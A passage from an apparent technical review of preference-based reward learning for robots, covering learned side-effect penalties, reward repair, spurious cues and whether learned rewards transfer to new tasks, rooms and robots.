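Four recent methods start from a task reward or a set of demonstrations and learn what is missing. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) learn a penalty for side effects. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a faulty reward. Cao and colleagues learn a similar correction, which they call a residual. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) ask people about the features that earlier demonstrations neglected.

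| Study | Who judged | Did it test side effects? | Did it reuse the learned part on a new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and Saisubramanian | Simulated judges, plus recordings of human play and gaze for one game | Yes | No |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Simulated judges | Only indirectly | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Simulated judges, plus five volunteers on one task | No | No |
| Merker and colleagues | Simulated judges, plus 12 people in a user study | Yes, mainly risks | No |

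### A penalty from several kinds of feedback

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the robot already has a good reward for the task and no information about side effects. The combined reward is

reward = θ₁ × task reward + θ₂ × learned penalty

where the designer fixes θ₁ and θ₂. Both were 1 in all the experiments.

The robot can ask a person to approve or reject an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. In some formats, she can also mark an unacceptable action as mildly or severely harmful. The robot can also use her gaze, by checking whether an action's result lines up with where she was looking. It converts all this feedback into labels of no, mild or severe side effect, and a classifier extends these labels to situations nobody has judged.

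The program decides where to ask by grouping similar situations and sampling more from the groups where its predictions have been most wrong. It decides how to ask by favouring formats that the person is likely to answer, that take little effort and that the classifier has learned well from. It also gives a bonus to formats it has rarely tried.

The final step converts the labels into penalties of 0, 5 and 10, which the designer set without input from the people who gave the labels. In the vase experiment, each move carries a penalty of 1, breaking a vase on carpet counts as mild, and breaking one on a hard floor counts as severe. A robot that would otherwise be certain to break a vase on the hard floor will therefore take up to ten extra moves to avoid it. If each move in the next task carried a penalty of 3, the robot would take at most three extra moves to avoid the same damage.

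Comparisons did relatively poorly in this system when the robot used them alone. The program marks the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable, even when both are safe or both are harmful. If both actions break a vase, one of them still gets a penalty of zero. This weakness comes from converting comparisons into absolute labels. A Bradley–Terry fit would record only that one action was better than the other. Corrections worked with fewer answers, and comparisons became more useful when the program combined them with corrections.

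Across four simulated domains, the full method caused about as few side effects as the best alternatives, or fewer. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that it did so without substantially affecting task performance, but the cost of completing the task varied a lot. In box pushing, the average cost rose from 39.8 without a penalty to 46.2 with the learned one. In what appears to be the vase domain, it rose from 36 to 63, compared with 54.5 for a robot given the true penalty. The learned penalty may have made the robot in that domain more cautious than necessary.

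The simulated judges always answered accurately, and Anand and Saisubramanian left user studies for later. An engineer could apply the same vase penalty to another errand in another room, because the classifier receives only whether a vase is present and whether the floor is carpeted, not the robot's position or goal. But someone had to know in advance that vases and carpets were the right features.

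### A correction to a faulty reward

Designers often find a bad incentive by watching a trained robot and then editing the reward by hand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this process, which they call Preference-Based Reward Repair. The repaired reward is

repaired reward = original reward + g(before, action, after)

where g is a neural network that scores each step from the situation before it, the action and the situation after it. It can therefore charge for a breakage just once.

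The program first trains a policy on the original reward. It then pairs attempts by that policy with attempts by a *reference policy*, an existing policy that may be mediocre but behaves differently. A judge compares the attempts in each pair, the program updates g, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the original reward gives the mug robot 1.39 for delivery and nothing for sparing the vase. The trained policy delivers the mug but breaks the vase, while a cautious reference policy leaves both where they are. Judges prefer the second outcome. To match the scores fitted earlier, the correction has to shift the difference between the two outcomes by 2.94 in favour of the intact vase. It could do this by subtracting 2.94 for the breakage or by adding 2.94 for leaving the mug alone. Both fit this pair equally well, but the second would score doing nothing above a careful delivery, so the robot would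 stop fetching mugs.

The fitting loss therefore has three parts:

- the usual Bradley–Terry loss on all pairs
- λ₁ times the average of g² for both attempts, over pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly
- λ₂ times the average of g² for the preferred attempt, over pairs that it ranked wrongly

The second part leaves the reward unchanged where it already works. The third favours lowering the score of the bad attempt over raising the score of the good one. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, so these assumptions can still be overridden by enough evidence.

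Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling autonomous cars on a highway and watering tomatoes in a grid world. The highway problem comes closest to a physical side effect. Its faulty reward is based on average speed, and the cars learn to block the on-ramp so other vehicles can't merge. After two rounds of repair, the method clearly outperformed every alternative on three problems and tied with one alternative on the highway problem. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives on all four. Without the two extra parts of the loss, results were worse and less stable because the program overvalued poor actions by the reference policy, much as in the mug example.

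Each average comes from three training runs, and a program compared whole attempts using the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired reward also did well, so the repair didn't depend on one policy. But these policies were trained for the same task, and in the insulin problem, much longer training eventually made the results worse.

The correction may also be hard to reuse because it corrects every error in the original reward, so it is purely a side-effect penalty only if the reward's sole error was leaving out side effects. If the mug reward overvalued speed as well as ignoring the vase, g would include a penalty for speed. Adding g to a newspaper reward that already weighted speed correctly would make the robot too slow.

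### A residual on a prior reward

Cao and colleagues also add a learned network to a reward that exists beforehand:

reward = prior + residual(observation, action, prior)

The prior can be a rough formula, code written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The program uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to fit the residual to comparisons.

The residual can add or subtract at most 1 at each step. Cao and colleagues note that it couldn't correct a prior with a much larger spread, so they divide the prior by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1. This works for a prior that gives a small reward at every step, but not for one that gives a large reward rarely. A reward of 10 in one step out of 200 has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the rule would leave it at 10, and a single penalty of 1 for breaking the vase would hardly offset it. The residual could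 outweigh the reward by penalizing many frames of shards, but that has the timing problem described earlier.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks with exact positions as input, such as pressing a button, opening a door and walking, and two with images. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. On two of these tasks, policies trained only on a prior succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, and adding the residual raised this to 100 per cent. The prior also made learning more robust to wrong labels. With 10 per cent of answers wrong, an existing preference method pressed the button in 16 per cent of attempts, compared with 98.8 per cent for the version that used a simple distance formula as its prior. With 15 per cent wrong, the success rates fell to 2.3 and 46 per cent.

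In a separate test, five volunteers compared animations of a robot opening a window, with a limit of 400 answers. The robot learned faster with a prior than without one. However, the volunteers' choices may partly reflect each clip's total reward, which the display showed as a guide. Showing people such numbers strongly changed their answers in the delivery-game experiments described earlier.

Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation with synthetic labels, then ran them on a real arm. In the hardest task, picking up a cube and moving it to a target, the version with a prior succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts after 600,000 training steps, and the version without one never succeeded. This shows that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real robot. However, they used the reward model only in simulation, and they did not count side effects in any experiment.

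The design could still serve the 2016 proposal if engineers reversed its usual roles, using a breakage penalty learned from mug deliveries as the prior and letting comparisons supply the reward for the newspaper task. Cao and colleagues did something similar with the walking robots. The prior rewarded only staying upright, so the residual had to supply all the reward for moving forward. But when they gave the method a prior with its sign reversed, so that it rewarded the opposite of the task, the residual learned to cancel it and the robot still succeeded every time. This suggests that the residual could also cancel a good penalty, for example if judges of the new task often preferred fast attempts in which the damage was out of view.

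### Questions about what the demonstrations missed

People who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything at once. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but forget about a person nearby. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a way to detect such neglected features from the demonstrations. Their method relied on the person to demonstrate again, whereas the newer method uses her comparisons instead.

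The reward is a weighted sum of named features, such as distance to the laptop, distance to the person and how upright the mug is. The program estimates a probability distribution over the weights from the demonstrations, then edits it. It keeps the estimates for features that the person demonstrated well. For neglected features, it discards the estimates and treats every weight as equally plausible. It also pulls the weights of irrelevant features, such as distance to an apple, towards zero, after polling a language model ten times on whether each feature matters.

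The program then uses the calculation described earlier to pick the pairs whose answers should be most informative. Nearly all the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the program mostly pairs attempts that differ in them. It can also show the person a short explanation that names the feature, with a request to focus on it.

Merker and colleagues first tested this with simulated people in two scenes, one with a coffee mug and one with a pointed utensil near a stove and a person. The edited distribution improved the quality of the chosen trajectories by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with standard active learning and averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed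 at them, two risks that can't be seen in the outcome.

When only one feature was missing, the explanations helped at first, but the results got worse with more questions because of the problem of scale. The simulated person attended only to the named feature, so the answers showed that distance to the person mattered but not how much it mattered compared with the laptop. The method also requires the squares of all the weights to sum to at most 1. If the weight on the person grows to 0.95, no other weight can exceed 0.31, so learning more about one risk pushes down the weights on the others.

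Twelve people then took part in a user study of the coffee scene, each answering ten questions in each of eight rounds. The rounds covered two neglected features, each with and without the edited distribution and with and without the explanation. The edited distribution and the explanation both led to significantly better rewards, and each increased the other's benefit. Explanations also made the questions easier and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants did not significantly prefer having them, and one was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

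The study is unusually relevant because real people made the comparisons, and the comparisons were about physical risk. But the researchers had told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. The study therefore measured how well a program recovers priorities that people have just learned, not whether people would have thought of those priorities themselves. A simulated person also provided the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so it didn't have to detect them.

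In the last test, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. It was supposed to stay clear of both and not point the blade at the cat. The program learned from a simulation of the kitchen, apparently with simulated answers, and the researchers ran only the best trajectories on the arm. After ten questions, the new method kept the knife away from the cat and the stove, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. Standard active learning brought the knife substantially closer to the cat when the demonstrations had neglected the cat, and closer to the stove when they had neglected the stove. When they had neglected where the blade pointed, the two methods behaved alike, because the recordings contained so many different blade angles that almost any set of questions covered them.

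Because the weights are separate, an engineer could easily take the cat's weight from this reward and use it for a robot that carries a hot pan. But the size of that weight is relative to the other weights in the knife task, so the engineer would have to decide again how much staying far from the cat should count. The features may also need changing. The stove feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, and since a stove is large, the gripper could pass close to its edge and still score well. The experiments included no moving objects, which limits what they show about avoiding a cat.

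## Why can a model that predicts people's choices fail in a new setting?

The vase penalty will work in another room only if the reward model learned to penalise breakage, rather than something that happened alongside it. The usual check is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training on which the model and the judge pick the same winner. But those comparisons normally come from the same robot, room and task as the training comparisons, so a model can get them right by penalising whatever happened alongside the breakage.

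### Four tests of transfer

Transfer means learning a preference model from people's labels in one setting, the *source setting*, and using it in a different one, the *target setting*, with few or no new labels. Four tests can show how well this works, listed from least to most strict.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Check the model's predictions on unused pairs from the source setting | Any cue that goes with the preferred outcome throughout the source setting |
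| Target accuracy | Check its predictions on labelled pairs from the target setting | Behaviour that appears in none of those pairs, and score gaps of the wrong size |
| Retraining | Train a new policy in the target setting on the model's scores alone, then measure what it does | Anything the measurement leaves out, and how the policy would do in a third setting |
| Fresh judgement | Ask people to judge the new policy's attempts | Damage out of view, slow damage and rare accidents |

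Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed how researchers evaluate learned rewards. Prediction accuracy is practical in user studies because it needs only people's answers, but Wilde and Alonso-Mora call it an indirect measure that depends on the choice of test pairs. When a program simulates the user, researchers know the true reward, so they can also compare the learned weights with the true ones or check how much true reward the resulting behaviour earns.

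Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that both of these measures can mislead. In their example, a robot drives along smooth curves and trades off a short path against less jerky movement. The user's true weights for the two are 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate of her weights is 0.4 and 0.6, and the other is 0.6 and 0.4, so both are equally close to the truth. On one route, the first estimate led to a path with 98 per cent of the best possible score, and the second to a path with 92 per cent. With a different destination, the first reached 95 per cent and the second 100 per cent. A researcher who had tested only the first route would have picked the worse estimate for the second.

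A model can fail in a new setting because the same small change in its weights can leave the best path unchanged in one layout but switch it to the other side of an obstacle in another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that in the worst case, good results in one setting guarantee nothing about another. To see how typical this is, they drew random weights for three simple planning problems and compared the scores in one layout with the scores in others. The average correlation was 0.44 for a mobile robot moving around people, 0.48 for simulated driving and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. A good score in one layout is therefore some evidence of a good score in another, but how much depends heavily on the task.

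Retraining also needs a way to measure the new policy, and a success rate would leave out side effects. Of the four tests, only fresh judgement examines the robot's new behaviour without a formula for what people mind. None of the experiments in the rest of this section includes fresh human judgement, because a program supplied the training labels and the policies were scored by known rewards or success criteria.

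### A cue that fits every label

Suppose that in the recorded mug deliveries, the arm moved fast in every attempt that broke the vase and slowly in every other attempt. The reward model can respond to both speed and breakage:

score = 1.39 × (mug delivered) − s × (arm moved fast) − b × (vase broken)

The labels determine only that s and b add up to 2.94, so any split between them fits equally well. Speed is then a *spurious cue*, a feature that goes with the preferred outcome in the training pairs but is not the reason for the preference.

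In a new room, the arm slowly pushes the vase off the table on its way to the mug. Judges compare this version of outcome B (mug delivered, vase broken) with outcome C (mug not delivered, vase intact). They choose C 83 per cent of the time, as they would in the old room.

| How the model splits the 2.94 | Prediction for A over B, old room | Prediction for C over B, new room |
|---|---|---|
| All on breakage | 95% | 83% |
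| Half on each | 95% | 52% |
| All on speed | 95% | 20% |

The three models make identical predictions in the old room, so held-out accuracy can't distinguish them. Regularisation that penalises squared weights favours the even split, because 1.47² + 1.47² is half of 2.94². The engineer would then use a breakage penalty of 1.47 in the new room.

Target accuracy might not reveal this error either, because the model still gives C a 52 per cent chance of winning and so agrees with most judges. But if the only way to reach the mug is a slow push past the vase, a policy trained on the model's scores would try it whenever the risk of breaking the vase was below about 95 per cent (1.39 divided by 1.47), compared with 47 per cent under the correct penalty. The model makes the opposite mistake in a room with no vase, scoring a fast, harmless delivery slightly below leaving the mug where it is.

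The judges need to see a slow attempt that breaks the vase or a fast one that leaves it intact. The question-choosing methods described earlier would favour pairs that include such an attempt, but only if the recordings contain one. Another 20,000 labels like the existing ones would not help.

### Accurate models and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for this problem in three simulated robot tasks. The tasks were reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They took a skilled policy for each task and replaced varying shares of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave 324 attempts of varying quality. A program labelled all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward. They then trained new policies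 on the reward learned from these labels and, for comparison, on the true one.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failed policies higher scores than the successful ones. The policies had learned to score well on that reward, so poor training doesn't explain these failures.

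In nearly all the feeding robot's recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further towards the head almost always improved the true reward. The model therefore learned to reward this direction of movement instead of closeness to the mouth. It correctly scored spilling food below feeding, but it gave its highest scores to moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin because high joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings.

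Even though the room, robot and task never changed in these experiments, training a policy took the robot into situations that the labels didn't cover, such as very fast spinning. A new room adds more unfamiliar situations.

More labels helped in only one task. The feeding robot's success rate rose from 5.7 per cent with 780 labels to 43.7 per cent with 7,140 and 60.3 per cent with the full set, but the scratching robot's never got above 1.3 per cent. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for entering situations outside the training data, but its performance got even worse.

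They then varied the conditions one at a time, starting with irrelevant inputs. The reward for reaching a target doesn't depend directly on joint angles or joint speeds. The arm did worse the more of these inputs the researchers left in, and much better when they removed them all. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because its misleading cue came from the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the model needed. Removing inputs also wouldn't work for the mug robot if its owner cared about both speed and breakage, because the model would then need both.

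Labelling errors also made the policies much worse while barely affecting held-out accuracy. One simulated judge chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made about 3 per cent of its labels wrong. The model fitted to these labels had a held-out accuracy at least as high as the model fitted to perfect labels, but it led to a far worse policy. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.

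The test closest to a physical side effect hid the food from the reward model. The simulated judge still took account of how much food reached the mouth and how much fell on the floor, but the model received only the other measurements. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth while spilling the food, and it succeeded in 4.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 97.3 per cent when the model could observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0 per cent of attempts without observing the food, so the robot had enough information to feed the person. The missing information mattered because the model needed it to work out why the judge preferred some attempts. (The figure of 97.3 per cent is much higher than the 60.3 per cent in the main experiment, so the two set-ups probably differed in other ways too.)

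In the scratching task, a scratch counted only if the tool touched the right place, had moved since the last contact and didn't press too hard. The model received all the measurements it needed to work this out but failed to combine them. It performed much better when the researchers added a signal that directly indicated a scratch. A breakage is a similar event, so a household reward model might benefit more from a reliable breakage detector than from thousands of extra labels. The engineer would still have to think of each kind of damage worth detecting.

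### Rewards that can't train a second robot

Labels collected throughout training correct the errors in the model that the current policy exploits. The final policy can therefore behave well even if the model is still wrong about situations that this policy no longer visits. Another robot would need a new policy, which starts out clumsy and may visit those situations.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by freezing learned rewards and training new policies on them from scratch. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and a program labelled the comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the original policy's total training from one million to eight million steps. For each amount of training, they fitted ten reward models and trained five new policies on each model.

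Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. With eight million steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that the model learned too little about bad running to guide an untrained policy. They did not find the same effect in small grid worlds. The mug robot could have this problem if its policy soon becomes skilled and makes mostly careful deliveries, because the labels may then contain little about the clumsy movements that a second robot will make at first.

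The researchers saw the errors directly in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies rarely left that room, so the labels contained little about the outside room. Some reward models gave high scores to outside squares by accident, and new policies went to those squares and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged the scores of five separately fitted networks, the accidental high scores shrank, and every new policy did at least as well as the original one. Averaging barely changed the original policies' performance, so its benefit was visible only after retraining. The researchers caution that averaging may not work on larger problems.

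### Wrong scores that still work

A model can also respond to the wrong thing and still train a good policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined what learned reward models respond to. They fitted the models directly to the true reward instead of to comparisons, which should have made the task easier. In one grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The researchers measured how much each pixel affected the model's output, used this to guess the rule the model had learned, and tested the guess on images they had edited by hand.

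The model gave a score of 1 whenever no goal block was visible, even if the researchers had deleted the block from the image, because an agent that reaches the block covers it. In a new version with a block in both corners, one block was always visible, so the model gave about 0 for reaching a goal instead of the correct 1. It gave slightly less than 0 everywhere else, so reaching a goal still scored highest. Policies trained on these scores did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward.

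A model can therefore have high target accuracy but produce a bad policy in retraining, or have low accuracy and produce a good one. The model with the even split between speed and breakage picks the right winner in the new room, but a robot trained with it is reckless. Michaud and colleagues' model gave the wrong scores in its new setting, but the policy trained with it was good. They note that their model would fail badly if the agent could find an object that removed all the goal blocks. Similarly, a model that penalises visible shards might work well until the robot learns to push them under the fridge.

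Their method could help engineers find such cues before training a robot. For the mug robot, engineers could edit a recording so that the arm moves slowly but the vase is broken, and check whether the score falls by the full 2.94. This tests only the cues that someone already suspects, and Michaud and colleagues warn that passing such checks could give a false sense of security.

### When the reward depends on how the robot moves

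Even a model that fits the labels perfectly may be impossible to reuse on another robot if it rests on the wrong assumption about how judges compare clips. Most programs assume that judges compare the reward collected within each clip, although the regret model fitted people's choices better in the delivery game. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what a program learns when people judge by regret but the program assumes they don't. The answer is the *optimal advantage*:

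A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

As in the regret formula, V(s) is the most reward still available from situation s. Q(s, a) is the reward the robot can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The advantage is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any other. The sum of the advantages over a clip is the negative of the clip's regret.

In the original setting, this mistake does little harm. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Using it this way can also speed up training, because each action's score already reflects its later consequences.

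In practice, the learned scores are only approximate, and small errors can affect whether the robot has an incentive to finish. If the scores around some loop of actions add up to more than zero, the robot can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the robot has an incentive to end the attempt, even when carrying on would be better. In tests on 30 random grid worlds with simulated judges, adding clips that continued past the end of an attempt, where nothing more happens, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

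A change in the robot's *dynamics*, meaning how it and its surroundings respond to its actions, is more serious. Both Q and V depend on the dynamics, so an advantage learned on one robot may be wrong for another. This follows from the definition of advantage, though Knox and colleagues did not test it.

In the earlier example, a broken vase took 20 points off the score, and the clip in which the arm accelerated until it could no longer stop had a regret of 18. The vase breaks in the seconds after the clip, when the regret is zero because the arm has no better option left. The learned function therefore subtracts 18 for accelerating towards the vase and nothing for breaking it.

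Now suppose an engineer uses this function to train a heavier arm that needs more room to stop. The arm brakes where the old one would have braked and slides into the vase. Braking was the old arm's best action at that point, so the function subtracts nothing for braking there, and it has no separate penalty for a broken vase. A lighter arm with better brakes could accelerate in the same way and still stop in time, but it would lose 18 points for doing so. A reward that subtracted 20 for a broken vase would work for all three arms, because each would learn where it had to brake.

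### Choosing comparisons that expose the cue

These experiments all date from 2020 to 2024 and used small networks or simple planners in simulation, so their failure rates don't describe current robots. But a larger network would not solve the underlying problem, because the labels fit several explanations, as in the speed-and-breakage example. Later work has tried to get more information from judges.

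Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied offline learning, in which the program fits the reward to a fixed set of recordings and can't request new attempts. They built six grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carried a glass of water that rippled when it moved and settled when it stopped. The agent usually stopped only at the goal, so a model could learn to reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. In the other three, either the goal was usually in the same place or the key the agent had to fetch was usually yellow, but the place or colour changed in the test. Poor attempts made up at most 10 per cent of the recordings, as they might in a real data set where failures are expensive.

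The IMPEC method ranks selected attempts from best to worst. The program picks the attempt whose rank should give the most information about the reward, and the judge compares it with a few attempts already on the list. Once the attempt has a place, the program can infer how it compares with the rest of the list without more input from the judge.

In five of the six tasks, policies trained on IMPEC's rewards earned more on average than those trained on rewards from ordinary comparisons or from two other methods of choosing questions. The evidence is modest because each average comes from five runs and only one of the six improvements over ordinary comparisons was clearly significant (p = 0.01). In a larger test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed in two runs and ordinary comparisons in six (p = 0.082). On the task used to test the effect of more data, ordinary comparisons needed 1,500 answers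 to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300.

The simulated judges made few mistakes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to errors. One wrong answer can misplace an attempt in the ordering and produce many wrong inferences. Ordering the recordings also wouldn't help if the arm were fast in every attempt that broke the vase and slow in all the others, because every ordering would fit both explanations, speed and breakage.

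### Asking judges for a reason

A judge who picks the intact vase could also say why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each comparison, such as "because it avoids collisions". A language model turns the task description and the reason into lists of numbers, θ and ψ. A trainable network turns the attempt into a list of the same length, φ, and the score is φ · θ (multiply matching entries and add up the results). The program splits φ into two parts:

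φ_reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The first part lies along the direction of the stated reason, and the second contains everything else. Each part multiplied by θ gives its share of the score. The fit then combines three aims:

- The reason's share alone should predict the judge's choice under the Bradley–Terry model.
- The remaining share should be equal for the two attempts.
- The reason's share should not take over the whole score.

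If the judge's reason is that the vase stayed intact, and the network represents breakage along that direction, the second aim pushes the weight on speed towards zero and leaves the full 2.94 on breakage. For judges who have several reasons, a looser version of the method lets the remaining share differ between the attempts, as long as it differs less than the reason's share.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks in which a robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. The test swapped the colours. The table shows how often the models picked the right winner after the swap, averaged over the tasks. It compares the stricter version of the method with a model fitted to the same comparisons without reasons.

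| What the model received | Training tasks | Comparisons only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, sizes and colours | 2 | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Positions, sizes and colours | 4 | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Images | 2 | 42.0% | 84.7% |
| Images | 4 | 70.5% | 98.5% |

Reasons helped most with images, where colour is easy to detect. Guessing would be right half the time, so the score of 42 per cent shows that the model often chose the wrong cube because of its colour. With exact measurements and four tasks, reasons made almost no difference, apparently because the model had already learned from the varied tasks that colour didn't matter.

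In a harder test with misleading background colours and several possible reasons, the looser version raised accuracy after the colour swap from 36.7 to 79.3 per cent on one task and from 22.7 to 90.0 per cent on another. Judges may not need to explain every choice, since accuracy on the picking task was 78.3 per cent with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs and 82.0 per cent with reasons for all of them. Policies trained on the reason-based scores also succeeded more often in the colour-swapped scenes, especially at picking and pulling. A later section covers a test of the method on a new task.

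A program made all the choices and supplied all the reasons, and every robot was simulated. In the cube tasks, the reason was always correct and always about size. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. People may also give a reason that sounds sensible but isn't why they made their choice.

The wording of a reason also can't separate two features that always occur together. The network learns which aspects of an attempt to place along the direction of "the vase stayed intact", so if every breakage in the recordings involves a fast arm, it could place speed there and still satisfy all three aims. Hwang and colleagues report the method's results only for models trained on at least two tasks. In the cube experiments, the same reason applied to tasks with opposite colours, so size was the only feature that fitted the reason in every task.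 For the mug robot, judges would have to give the same reason in another task where the vase sometimes breaks during slow movements. The reason would also have to be specific, because "it was more careful" could describe either the slow arm or the intact vase.

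## Do learned preferences hold in new rooms and with new objects?

Most of the failures in the previous section happened without any change of room. Moving the mug robot to another kitchen adds a difficulty, because the vase may be somewhere else or there may be a glass jug instead. Whether a learned penalty still applies there depends on how the reward model represents the surroundings. Researchers wrote that representation by hand in the earliest studies, but recent systems have to learn it from camera images.

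### Describing a room by what people are doing in it

A robot can annoy people without touching anything, for example by rolling between a viewer and the television. In *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) set out to learn which routes people mind. They built 122 simulated bedrooms and living rooms from photographs found online, added human figures, and recorded 2,500 short videos of a robot crossing the rooms. Non-experts watched the videos over the internet and marked stretches of each as good, neutral or bad. They rated one video at a time instead of comparing pairs, and they didn't say what bothered them.

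The cost function ignores where the robot is in the room as such. It uses the robot's position relative to six activities, such as watching, walking and working. For activities that connect a person to something farther away, such as watching television, the cost of a point on the route is

cost = (angle around the person) × (angle around the object) × (position between them)

The last factor measures position as a fraction of the distance from the person to the object. A robot that crosses one metre in front of a viewer whose television is four metres away is at 0.25, and so is a robot that crosses half a metre in front of a viewer whose television is two metres away. A cost learned in one room therefore also applies to a larger or smaller one. For close-up activities such as working at a desk, the cost depends on the robot's angle and distance from the person. The cost of a route is the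 product of the costs of its points.

A robot that passes in front of three viewers may have disturbed any of them, and the label doesn't show which. The program therefore estimates how likely each activity is to explain each stretch that people marked as bad, adjusts the cost function's 30 parameters to match, and repeats. It fits the cost only to these stretches. If no video in any room shows the robot squeezing past the back of a chair, that position has no bad labels, and nothing in the data leads the program to give it a high cost.

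Jain and colleagues tested the cost function on rooms they had not used to fit it. In one version, the training rooms were the same type as the test rooms. In the other, they trained on living rooms and tested on bedrooms, or the reverse. The table shows how often each cost function put two routes in the wrong order, judged by the users' labels.

| Cost function | Errors in bedrooms | Errors in living rooms |
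|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 48% |
| Stay far from objects | 46% | 42% |
| Count interrupted activities, using experts' rules | 30% | 23% |
| PlanIt, trained on the same type of room | 32% | 19% |
| PlanIt, trained on the other type of room | 27% | 17% |

Changing the type of room did no measurable harm, and error rates were slightly lower. Jain and colleagues attribute this to bedrooms being harder to learn from, because they contained three activities on average and living rooms about two. But this would explain only the bedroom column, since the model tested on living rooms also did slightly better after training on bedrooms. Both differences could be due to chance, because these figures have standard errors of three to five points.

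The learned cost beat the experts' rules by at most six points, and the same caution applies to that comparison. The learned cost clearly beat the rule of staying far from objects, so people were judging more than distance.

The study measured target accuracy on recorded routes. The simulator supplied the location of every person, object and activity, which a real robot would have to work out from its sensors. Jain and colleagues also demonstrated the learned cost on a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, but did not make a measured comparison. The robot drove around a person watching football instead of taking the shortest route, which would have blocked the view.

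In another part of the project, people labelled videos of a robot handling a knife near a person. The learned cost was highest when the blade pointed at the person and when the knife was near the face. Jain and colleagues show a map of this cost but give no error rate for it in unseen rooms.

### Learning from improvements to a path

Carrying objects creates more ways to cause damage than driving does. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, introduced a way to teach a robot preferences about carrying and tested it on grocery checkout tasks. The user only has to suggest a path slightly better than the robot's, rather than demonstrate the best one. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, described a fuller system with 35 household tasks and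 16 checkout tasks.

The user can pick a better path from a ranked list on a touch screen, or correct one point of the path by moving the robot's arm or a marker on the screen. Each answer amounts to a labelled comparison in which the improved path beats the proposed one. The score is a weighted sum of features, and the program updates the weights after every answer:

new weights = old weights + features(improved path) − features(proposed path)

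To make the weights reusable, the system describes objects by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. It learns separate weights for each pair of properties, one from the carried object and one from a nearby object. These weights apply to how close the objects come and whether one passes above the other. If the user moves a path for a mug of water away from a laptop, the correction lowers the score for carrying liquids over electronics. The lower score will also apply to carrying liquids over a tablet in another kitchen, even if the model has never scored that tablet.

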